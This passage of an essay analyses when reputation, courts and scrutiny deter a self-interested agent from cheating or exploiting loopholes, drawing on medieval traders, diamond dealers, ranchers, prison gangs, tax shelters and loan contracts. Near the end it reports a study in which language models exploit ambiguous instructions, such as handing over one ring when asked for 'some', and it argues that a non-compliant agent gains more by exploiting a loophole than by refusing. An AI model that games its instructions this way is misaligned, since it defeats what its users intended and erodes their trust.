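Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition of traders existed, and that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership. In their view, the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

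They also read the examples differently. They suggest that Khallūf may have shared his profit to make it easier to end an unsatisfactory partnership, and they note that Abūn's accusers spoke in a court of law. They add that many lawsuits may be missing from the Geniza, because Muslim courts required documents in Arabic script and the custom of saving papers applied to those in Hebrew characters.

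Greif replies that the "court" in Abūn's letter was a *majlis*, a word for any hall or courtyard where people gathered. The lawsuit over Khallūf's partnership came twelve years after he shared the profit, and it concerned the accounts. Some of the Geniza's many papers in Arabic script show Maghribis using Muslim courts for other business. Greif had already complained in an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), that his critics kept citing legal actions unrelated to trade.

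By Greif's count, Edwards and Ogilvie cite at most four lawsuits between Maghribi merchants and their agents, and they cite one of them 13 times. In a collection of 745 documents, he finds at most six court papers about such disputes. He also counts 13 legal cases about the property of agents who died abroad. Merchants dealt with agents throughout their careers, so if they had routinely sued them, those lawsuits should have far outnumbered the cases about dead agents' property.

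Greif has pointed out that a court with few cases may still keep merchants honest, so he also asks what the Jewish court could have done to a cheat. It awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments, and had trouble reaching anyone who moved away. Yahūda ben Mūsā formed a partnership in about 1075 and received neither accounts nor money from his partner. He went to court ten years later, after hearing that the partner was in Fustat.

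Some of the evidence supports both sides. Yaḥyā's accuser had appealed to a court several times without result, and in a new petition he threatened to tell Jewish communities everywhere what Yaḥyā had done. Greif concludes that the court was weak and gossip was strong. But the accuser was still petitioning a court, so he evidently thought a ruling was worth having. Greif also accepts that courts made misconduct public and helped define what counted as cheating, much like the judge without police in the law-merchant model.

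Other scholars have taken positions in between. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, finds that the business community did help enforce agreements as a group, though not in the way Greif proposed. Her later book (2012) describes traders who used both gossip and legal mechanisms. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the letters and concluded that reputation might have supported this trade with little or no use of public courts. In a small-world network, most people know others in their own cluster, and a few links join the clusters, so news can travel far in a few steps. Reputation can spread this way without a closed group, so Bernstein's account avoids one of Edwards and Ogilvie's objections.

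The letters are good evidence that an agent accused of cheating could lose business with people he had never wronged. They cannot show how often agents cheated without being suspected, or how agents would have behaved without courts. But an agent tempted to steal the pepper only had to consider his total loss, whether it would come from gossip or a judge.

Neither threat would deter an agent who had lost interest in trade. Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother to Fustat with a large consignment of goods, and the brother became an alchemist's student. The alchemist fled from his debts, and the authorities seized the goods. The brother bribed the authorities to get the goods back, and Abraham then had to ask a court to help him recover the goods. Greif suggests that the brother saw his future in alchemy and so had little reason to protect his reputation as a trader.

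### Diamond dealers

The modern diamond trade poses a similar problem. Benham, in *Stateless Commerce*, a review of the legal scholar Barak Richman's book of the same name, describes diamonds as untraceable and worth $30 million a pound. Dealers often take them on credit. Richman (2002), in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, explains that this is especially risky because the stones are valuable and easy to carry and hide. By the time a court orders a dealer to pay, the dealer and the diamonds may be in another country.

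*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes how New York diamond dealers settle disputes mostly without the courts. Members of the diamond exchange, or bourse, agree to take their disputes to its arbitrators. If the loser does not pay, the bourse posts his name and picture in the trading hall and informs bourses in other countries. An American court will usually enforce an arbitrator's award, but by the time his picture is posted, a dealer has already lost much of the trust he needs to earn a living.

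Losing trade may not deter a large theft. Suppose a dealer holds stones worth 500 on credit and earns 30 a year by honest trade. At δ = 0.9, losing that trade would cost her 270, so she would do better to steal the stones. Many New York dealers belonged to close Orthodox Jewish communities, where a thief could also lose her friends and her family's standing. If she valued these at another 30 a year, theft would cost her 540, which is more than the stones are worth, so she would pay for them.

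Richman also points to the dealers' family businesses. Unlike the grain merchant who plans to retire abroad under another name, a dealer who is about to retire still has something to lose if her children will inherit her good name.

The system has weakened as the trade has changed. Richman reports in *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* that low-wage workers in India have displaced better-paid Western merchants, and that De Beers, a large diamond company, has begun to bypass middlemen and sell directly to consumers. Public demands for political oversight have also exposed once-secretive networks to scrutiny. Richman recounts in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) that by 2017 merchants trusted one another less and had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

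In the models of repeated dealing, trust suffers when honest trade becomes less profitable. If the dealer's income from honest trade falls from 30 to 20 a year, stealing the stones costs her 450 instead of 540, so stones worth 500 are worth stealing again, even though her community is as close-knit as before. Newcomers could have a similar effect, because they have less to lose by being excluded from the community.

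Keeping promises to other dealers also differs from obeying the law. In the United States, competitors who agree not to deal with someone may violate antitrust law. A dealer could therefore have a selfish reason to join an illegal boycott if the others would shun her for refusing.

### Ranchers in Shasta County

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found a clearer separation between cooperation and law in rural northern California. For *Order without Law* (1991), he interviewed ranchers and other residents of Shasta County about what they did when cattle strayed onto a neighbor's land. By law, a rancher was generally not liable for damage to unfenced land in areas called "open range", but in "closed range" he was liable even if he had been careful.

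Ellickson found that this distinction barely affected how neighbors settled disputes. They generally agreed that an owner should control his cattle and make up for any damage, whatever the law required. The owner might apologize, collect the animals and help repair a fence. Neighbors also kept a rough mental account of favors and injuries, so that small debts canceled out over the years.

If a livestock owner ignored complaints, his neighbors complained about him to others. Some threatened to kill or injure his animals, which the law generally forbade. Neighbors regarded suing one another as bad behavior in itself, and the businessmen Macaulay studied had also been reluctant to sue their customers. Neighbors tended to divide the cost of a shared fence according to how much livestock each kept, although a California statute, which few of them knew about, called for equal shares.

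A selfish rancher in open range has a good reason to pay for a neighbor's vegetables if his cattle trample them. Suppose paying costs him 50, and refusing would lose him help with lost cattle and broken fences worth 10 a year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the lost help is worth 90 to him, so he pays. The law does not require him to pay, and his reason would be just as strong if the law forbade payment but never punished anyone for it. He would have the same kind of reason to keep quiet about someone who had illegally killed a stray bull if his neighbors expected him to.

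Residents used the law more when dealing with people outside these relationships. When a car hit a cow on the highway, for example, the driver was often a stranger, and insurance companies and lawyers might get involved. Gossip also had little effect on one rancher, who did not mind what his neighbors thought of him. He let his cattle wander despite years of complaints, and the neighbors eventually asked the county to turn the area into closed range.

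Ellickson proposed that close-knit groups develop norms that maximize their members' combined welfare in everyday dealings. The Shasta evidence fits this hypothesis, but the hypothesis is hard to test, because an observer who already knows what a group does can usually think of some way it helps the members. The hypothesis also does not predict that the norms will benefit outsiders.

### Criminals who keep their word

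A prisoner who sells heroin cannot sue a customer who does not pay. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek argues that California's prison gangs grew partly because they solved such problems. When the prisons held fewer people, prisoners relied on an informal "convict code" and on knowing who had broken it. The state's prison population then grew from about 25,000 in 1980 to more than 160,000 in the mid-2000s, and prisoners could no longer keep track of everyone's reputation.

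A gang makes this easier by taking responsibility for its members. If one of them fails to pay for drugs, the gang may pay his debt, make him work it off, or beat him. A seller who has never heard of the customer needs to know only whether the gang keeps its word.

Gangs also have a selfish reason to limit violence, since guards may respond to a riot by locking everyone in their cells, which stops the drug trade. A prisoner who cares only about himself therefore has good reasons to pay his debts and avoid starting fights. But if the gang orders him to attack someone, he may have more to fear from refusing than from a longer sentence.

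Skarbek uses the same reasoning to explain how the Mexican Mafia, a California prison gang, collects payments from street drug dealers in Southern California. The dealers expect to end up sooner or later in jail, where the gang can protect or hurt them. More arrests should deter some people from dealing, but they also give those who continue a stronger reason to obey the gang.

In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta examines how criminals come to trust each other. They have to find partners among people who are likely to be dishonest and might work for the police. A newcomer can show that he is not an undercover officer by committing a crime that the police would not allow an officer to commit. Criminals can also give each other evidence of their past crimes, so that each can ruin the other.

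When criminals hold evidence against each other, the law's penalties help to enforce their bargain. Suppose each of two smugglers could gain 70 by cheating the other, but each has evidence that would send the other to prison, a loss equivalent to 300. Neither will cheat if he thinks there is more than about a 23 percent chance that his partner would use the evidence in return. A longer prison sentence makes the partnership more stable, as long as the threat remains believable. A smuggler who goes to the police may have to admit his own part in the crimes, which makes him less likely to carry out the threat. If prosecutors offer leniency to whoever confesses first, he can carry it out more safely, but he may also betray a partner who has been honest with him.

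Some ways of earning criminals' trust are hard to undo. A gang tattoo on a man's face makes it difficult for him to get an honest job, so his partners can be more confident that he will stay. If he later wants to live within the law, lawful employers may offer him too little to make it worthwhile.

Researchers learn about these arrangements mostly from prisoners, informants and trials, so they cannot tell how often criminals cheat each other and get away with it. But the cases still show that an agent can care a great deal about its reputation and break the law.

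### Allies who gain from lawful conduct

A selfish agent's allies give the agent a reason to obey the law only if they benefit when the agent obeys. The grain merchant's customers benefit when she obeys laws against cheating them. Her other partners may have no interest in the customs duty she owes, but they can still suffer if she is caught evading it.

Suppose a lender has lent a trader 80, which he can recover only from her ship, and her smuggling creates a 10 percent chance on each voyage that customs officers will seize the ship. He expects to lose 8 a voyage because of the smuggling. Even if he has no objection to smuggling, he will charge her at least that much more or lend to someone else.

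She might win him over by sharing the profits. If smuggling saves her 20 a voyage and she gives him half, he gains 10 and expects to lose 8, so he would rather she smuggled. If customs officers then searched twice as many ships and the chance of seizure rose to 20 percent, he would expect to lose 16 and would again have a selfish reason to want her to pay the duty.

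## Whether it pays to exploit loopholes

It is harder to argue from self-interest against exploiting a loophole than against breaking the law, because someone who exploits a loophole may have no penalty to fear and nothing to hide. Unlike a smuggler, who has to keep the route secret, a merchant who finds a way of importing grain that the customs law does not tax can explain it to the customs officer. The probability of discovery, q, is then 1, but the legal penalty, F, is zero. Strangers also have less reason to shun her, because no court has announced that she did anything wrong.

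Her openness has one drawback, because rivals can copy what she does. Once they all save the duty, competition will force them to pass most of the saving on to buyers.

### Choices, gaps and contrived steps

People use the word "avoidance" for very different things. *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance* (Graham, Hanlon and colleagues, 2014) applies it to everything from buying municipal bonds to using tax shelters. Congress exempts the interest on most municipal bonds from tax because it wants people to lend to cities, so an investor who buys them to save tax is doing what Congress wants.

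Suppose the duty on grain is 20 a cargo, but the law exempts seed so that farmers will plant more. A merchant who switches from grain to seed is doing what the exemption was meant to encourage, so she isn't exploiting a loophole. Now suppose the law taxes grain "in sacks", because everyone used sacks when it was written, and she pours hers loose into the hold. She has found an unforeseen gap. Or suppose the law exempts cargoes that land first at a poor island, to give the dockers there work. She lands one sack, loads it again and sails on. This is a contrived transaction, which satisfies the wording of the law and has no other purpose.

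Nobody has a reason to object to the seed. Lawmakers will want to tax the loose grain once they hear of it, but a judge may feel bound by the words "in sacks". The stop at the island is the riskiest of these schemes, because the merchant cannot explain it without mentioning the duty. But the boundaries are not always clear, since lawmakers might be content if she landed half the cargo and kept the dockers busy for a day.

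### Judges who look at the purpose

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another company. If it had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. To pay less, she created a new company, had the shares transferred to it, dissolved it within days and took the shares as its owner. Each step followed the wording of the statute on corporate reorganizations, but in 1935 the US Supreme Court held that this was not the kind of reorganization the statute was meant to cover, and she had to pay the tax.

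American courts developed this approach into a general anti-avoidance rule, the economic substance doctrine. As Graham and colleagues explain it, a transaction must have a genuine business purpose beyond reducing tax, and must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often uses such doctrines against transactions that may be technically legal but go against the law's intent. The island stop would fail both tests, but the loose grain might pass because it saves the merchant the cost of sacks.

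Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into statute in 2010 and added a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer had not disclosed the relevant facts. Disclosure therefore halves the penalty, but the taxpayer still has to pay it.

The duty of good faith also limits the use of loopholes in contracts. American law reads this duty into every contract, so neither side may use the wording to destroy what the other bargained for. Suppose a contract lets the buyer reject grain that does not satisfy him, and he rejects a sound cargo because the market price has fallen. The wording seems to allow this, but a court would probably find that he had acted in bad faith and owed the seller damages.

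The duty is weaker against something the contract expressly permits. *Price Discipline for Non-Price Loan Terms* (Badawi, Buccola and Nini, 2023) describes a maneuver called an uptier, in which a borrower and a bare majority of its lenders agree to push the other lenders down the order of repayment, although all had seemed to rank equally. For example, a company might owe 10 to each of ten lenders and have assets worth 50. If the lenders share equally, each gets 5. If six vote themselves to the front, they get about 8.3 each and the other four get nothing.

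According to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *CLOs Adding Flexibility to Engage in Liability Management*, excluded lenders have argued that such deals breach the duty of good faith, as well as terms that can only be changed by unanimous vote. Borrowers reply that the deals are allowed on a strict reading, and they often cite an exception for buying back loans on the "open market". On December 31, 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that an uptier by the mattress maker Serta Simmons was not an open-market purchase. The same day, a New York court upheld a similar deal whose contract lacked those words. A selfish borrower therefore has to predict how a judge will read a particular phrase, and can't assume that the contract's purpose will prevail or that it won't.

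### Lawmakers who close the gap

Lawmakers can also rewrite a law to close a loophole. In 1984 the campaign group Citizens for Tax Justice published the tax rates of more than 200 large American companies, many of them very low. Commentators credit that report with helping to bring about the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed many corporate loopholes (Hanlon and Slemrod 2007, *What Does Tax Aggressiveness Signal?*).

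A new law that applies only to the future gives the merchant no reason to hold back. It may even give her a reason to hurry, since she can keep whatever she saves before the law changes. A retroactive change takes back the saving but leaves her no worse off than if she had paid the duty all along, apart from her lawyers' fees and the trouble of undoing the arrangement. In 1997 the IRS retroactively ended a tax shelter, based on a special kind of preferred stock, that would have cost the government nearly $7 billion over ten years. Companies had to unwind deals that were mostly a month or two old, but they paid no penalties. Their shares rose by an average of 1.56 percent relative to the market around the time of the news. Hanlon and Slemrod are unsure why, but one possibility they mention is that investors were pleased to learn how hard the companies were trying to save tax.

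Lawmakers can deter exploiters more strongly if they can leave them worse off than before. To catch the loose grain, they might tax everything that arrives loose, including the coal the merchant has always imported free of duty. The threat alone can be enough. When the toolmaker Stanley Works announced that it would move its legal home to Bermuda to save tax, its value rose by $199 million. It dropped the plan, partly because members of Congress proposed to penalize such moves and partly because the public thought them unpatriotic.

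### Partners who rewrite the contract

A trading partner can respond to the use of a loophole without a court or a legislature. Suppose the merchant saves 30 by shipping the mouldy grain that her contract's wording allows. Her buyer stays, but he insists on inspecting every future cargo, which costs her 5 each time. At a discount factor, δ, of 0.9, the inspections cost her 45 in today's terms, so she would have been better off shipping good grain. At 0.8 they cost her only 20, so she still gains from shipping the mouldy grain.

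Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, examined whether lenders respond like this buyer. After Serta Simmons's uptier in 2020, new loans became much more likely to block uptiers. In a dropdown, a borrower moves collateral out of its lenders' reach and borrows against it again. The clothing retailer J. Crew did this in 2016, but the share of new loans open to a dropdown changed little afterward. Buccola and Nini suggest that lenders may want borrowers to have this freedom because it can help a struggling company raise money. They also report that loan agreements introduced terms to keep intellectual property, such as brand names, out of dropdowns, probably because it is hard to value.

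Lenders have left some openings even for uptiers. A lender who expects to be in the majority next time has little reason to abolish them. A borrower can carry out an uptier only if its contract lets it buy back or exchange some lenders' loans and not others', and the law firm Cahill (2025) found no general effort to limit such deals in that year's new loans. S&P Global's *A Closer Look At Uptier Priming And Asset Drop-Down Provisions* (2023) describes a growing amount of new language about uptiers and drop-downs in the rules of funds that invest in loans, and Schulte Roth & Zabel present such changes as giving the funds more freedom to take part.

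When lenders respond to the use of a loophole with stricter terms, those terms deter less than they seem to, because they apply to every later borrower. The company that provoked them bears only a small part of the cost, and a company close to bankruptcy may have little to lose, since it may never borrow on ordinary terms again.

### A saving weighed against later scrutiny

Officials who lose money when a merchant uses a loophole may look harder at the rest of her business, even if they can't punish her for using it. As in Harrington's model of an enforcer who remembers past conduct, one maneuver would then bring her many seasons of closer scrutiny.

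Suppose a contrived transaction would save her 100 once, and her lawyer charges 10 to arrange it. If a court rejects it, she repays the 100 with a penalty of 20. Whether or not she wins, officials will search her ships and question her accounts, which costs her 8 a season from next season on. If r is the chance that a court rejects the scheme, it pays when

100 − 10 − 120r > the present value of the later scrutiny.

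At δ = 0.9, permanent scrutiny costs 72 in today's terms and three seasons of it cost about 20.

| How long the scrutiny lasts | Highest r at which the scheme pays |
|---|---|
| No scrutiny | 75% |
| Three seasons | 59% |
| Permanently | 15% |

Most of the restraint comes from officials who remember her. Without their scrutiny, she should try even a scheme that will probably fail. The penalty matters less, since removing it would raise the first figure only from 75 to 90 percent.

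The figure of 8 a season applies only if her other accounts are in order. If she has also been evading duty on wine, the officials might find out, and the scrutiny could cost her far more. An agent that secretly breaks other rules therefore has more reason to avoid a conspicuous loophole than one that breaks none.

### How people judge a deliberate misunderstanding

Psychologists have studied loopholes in families, where one person may not want to follow another's instructions. *Loopholes* gives the example of a child who was told to put the tablet down. The child put it down on the table and went on watching the movie.

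Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that exploiting loopholes was common and took many forms, and it seemed to begin at around five or six. Bridgers and colleagues propose that people look for loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. People can simply refuse if they are under no pressure, and they have no use for a loophole if they share the other person's goal.

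They also asked people to judge stories in which a child did as a parent asked, openly refused, or exploited a loophole. Adults expected the child to get into less trouble for exploiting a loophole than for refusing, but more than for doing as asked. Older children distinguished loopholes from refusal more clearly than younger ones did. If these judgments are accurate, a selfish agent that won't comply does better to exploit a loophole than to refuse openly.

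The leniency shown to people who use loopholes has limits. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) found in *Skirting the Sacred* that deliberate misunderstandings look worse when they involve a moral violation. A child who is told "don't hit your brother" and kicks him instead can't expect much leniency. A loophole may also be harder to excuse the second time, because the listener can no longer pretend to have misunderstood.

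The people in these experiments had nothing at stake and were judging children, mostly in small matters. A lender who has lost millions may find a clever reading of the contract no more forgivable than a default. But the experiments suggest why outsiders are often slow to condemn a company that has kept to the letter of the law.

Finding a loophole also takes some skill. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), which draws on work by Bridgers and others, an agent must represent its own goal, infer the other person's, see that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. In one of the paper's tests, a language model's goal is to keep as many gold rings as possible, and a user asks for some of them. The model can exploit the ambiguity of "some" by handing over only one. Stronger models could find and use such loopholes.

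### What tax avoidance does to a reputation

Much of the evidence on adults with money at stake comes from corporate tax shelters. This evidence is only partly about loopholes, because some shelters turned out to be illegal and others were never challenged.

*What does tax aggressiveness signal?* (Hanlon and Slemrod, 2009) found that a company's share price falls on average when the press reports that it has used a tax shelter. In the 2007 draft, which covers 108 reports, the fall averaged 0.44 percent over three days, too little to distinguish from zero. It was 1.16 percent for reports in major newspapers, compared with about 9 percent for companies that have to correct their accounts. The fall may reflect expected legal costs rather than lost trust.

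Two results in the draft suggest that investors worry more about the IRS than about the company's good name. Share prices did not clearly react when the press described a shelter that no official was investigating, or when Citizens for Tax Justice published its lists of companies' tax rates in 1984, 2000 and 2004. Those lists accused nobody of breaking the law. Retailers may be an exception, since their shares fell further than other companies', but the sample included only eight reports about them.

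In *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance*, Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock (2014) studied 118 companies that had faced public scrutiny over tax shelters. They found little sign that chief executives, finance chiefs or auditors left as a result, that sales fell, that the companies had to advertise more, or that their media coverage worsened. Share prices fell at first but recovered within a few weeks, and the companies avoided as much tax afterward as before.

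Executives nonetheless say they worry about reputation. Graham and colleagues surveyed corporate tax executives in 2007 and analyzed the answers of 595 companies. Of the 509 that said whether they had considered and turned down a tax scheme sold by an outside adviser, 395 had. The survey asked these companies which reasons for turning it down had been important.

| Reason for turning the scheme down | Share who called it important |
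|---|---|
| It lacked a business purpose or economic substance | 86.1% |
| It might harm the company's reputation | 69.5% |
| The IRS might detect and challenge it | 62.1% |
| The media might criticize the company | 57.6% |

The most common reason given was the test that purposive judges apply. Reputation came second, and companies that called it important also tended to pay more tax over the long run and seemed less likely to use tax shelters. This suggests that the answers were at least partly sincere, although executives may prefer to cite reputation rather than the risk of losing in court.

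### Why the fear and the evidence can both be right

Like the studies of fraud, these studies include only companies that were found out. Graham and colleagues point out that the companies with the most to lose may never have used a shelter. Suppose a scheme would save any company 40. If customers heard of it, a chain of shops would lose 100 in trade, while a maker of machine parts would lose 5. Only the parts maker uses the scheme, so a researcher measures a reputational penalty of 5, even though the chain was right to expect a penalty of 100.

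Some evidence fits this explanation. *An Examination of Reputational Costs and Tax Avoidance* (2017) finds that companies with valuable consumer brands avoid less tax. But the researchers cannot see what would have happened if those companies had avoided more. The executives may be wrong to think customers would care, and a company that always holds back never finds out. When reporters wrote about Starbucks's low tax payments in Britain in 2012 and protesters picketed its shops, the company offered to pay about $16 million more than it owed. The offer shows that Starbucks was worried, but not that it would otherwise have lost $16 million in sales.

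The penalty may also depend on the political mood. Dhaliwal, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *The Incidence, Valuation, and Management of Tax-Related Reputational Costs*, studied 2011, when widespread protests drew attention to corporate tax avoidance. Companies that avoided more tax got more negative coverage that year. A company planning a ten-year scheme has to allow for such a year even if the current one is calm.

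Managers may have reasons to avoid tax loopholes other than the risk of losing sales. In a study described by the American Accounting Association (2017), James Chyz and Fabio Gaertner found that, after Congress tightened corporate accounting rules in 2002, being among the fifth of companies with the lowest tax rates relative to a benchmark helped to predict that a chief executive would lose their job. This is in some tension with the finding of Gallemore and colleagues, although paying very low taxes is different from having a tax shelter publicized. A chief executive who cares only about keeping her job might therefore refuse a scheme that would benefit her shareholders.

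Investors who dislike tax avoidance could in principle punish it too. In a model by Levine and Sansing, their presence means that a tax-avoiding company has to offer a higher return for the risk of holding its shares, which lowers its share price. But other investors may be pleased, because *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* observes that investors can also learn from public criticism that a company is paying less tax.

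*Corporate Tax Shaming* (Hanlon, Hoopes and Shackelford, 2025) reviews the research on consumers, employees, politicians, suppliers and investors. It concludes that companies often see a risk to their reputation and change their behavior to avoid attention, but that there is no strong evidence that any of these groups responds meaningfully to tax shaming.

New disclosure rules may provide a better test. A European Union directive requires large multinationals to publish key financial data country by country, starting in 2026. Incerti and Soffe (2026), in *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming*, studied how banks behaved in advance. The effects were weaker for the very largest banks and for those that serve consumers, which they take as a sign that the banks most exposed to public shaming were still guarding against it. This is hard to interpret because, within days of the directive's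 announcement, the finance ministers of seven large economies agreed on a global minimum tax, which also reduced the reward for avoidance.

### When restraint pays

Tax avoidance, like pollution, harms people other than a company's customers, so the customers have little reason to punish it. But a merchant who uses a loophole in a contract to deliver mouldy grain harms the buyer, who can order from someone else next season. She therefore has a good reason to respect the contract's purpose, even if she would win in court.

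The tax authority bears the loss, but it cannot refuse to deal with the merchant. It can only challenge the scheme or watch her more closely. Her reasons for restraint depend on whether judges will look past the wording of the rule and whether she will still be importing grain when the inspectors come back. If the judge enforces only the words "in sacks" and the inspectors treat every ship alike, a selfish merchant should pour the grain into the hold and keep the saving until lawmakers change the rule.

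A merchant on her last voyage has even less reason to hold back, because officers can seize a smuggler's ship but must let hers sail if she has only used a gap in the law.
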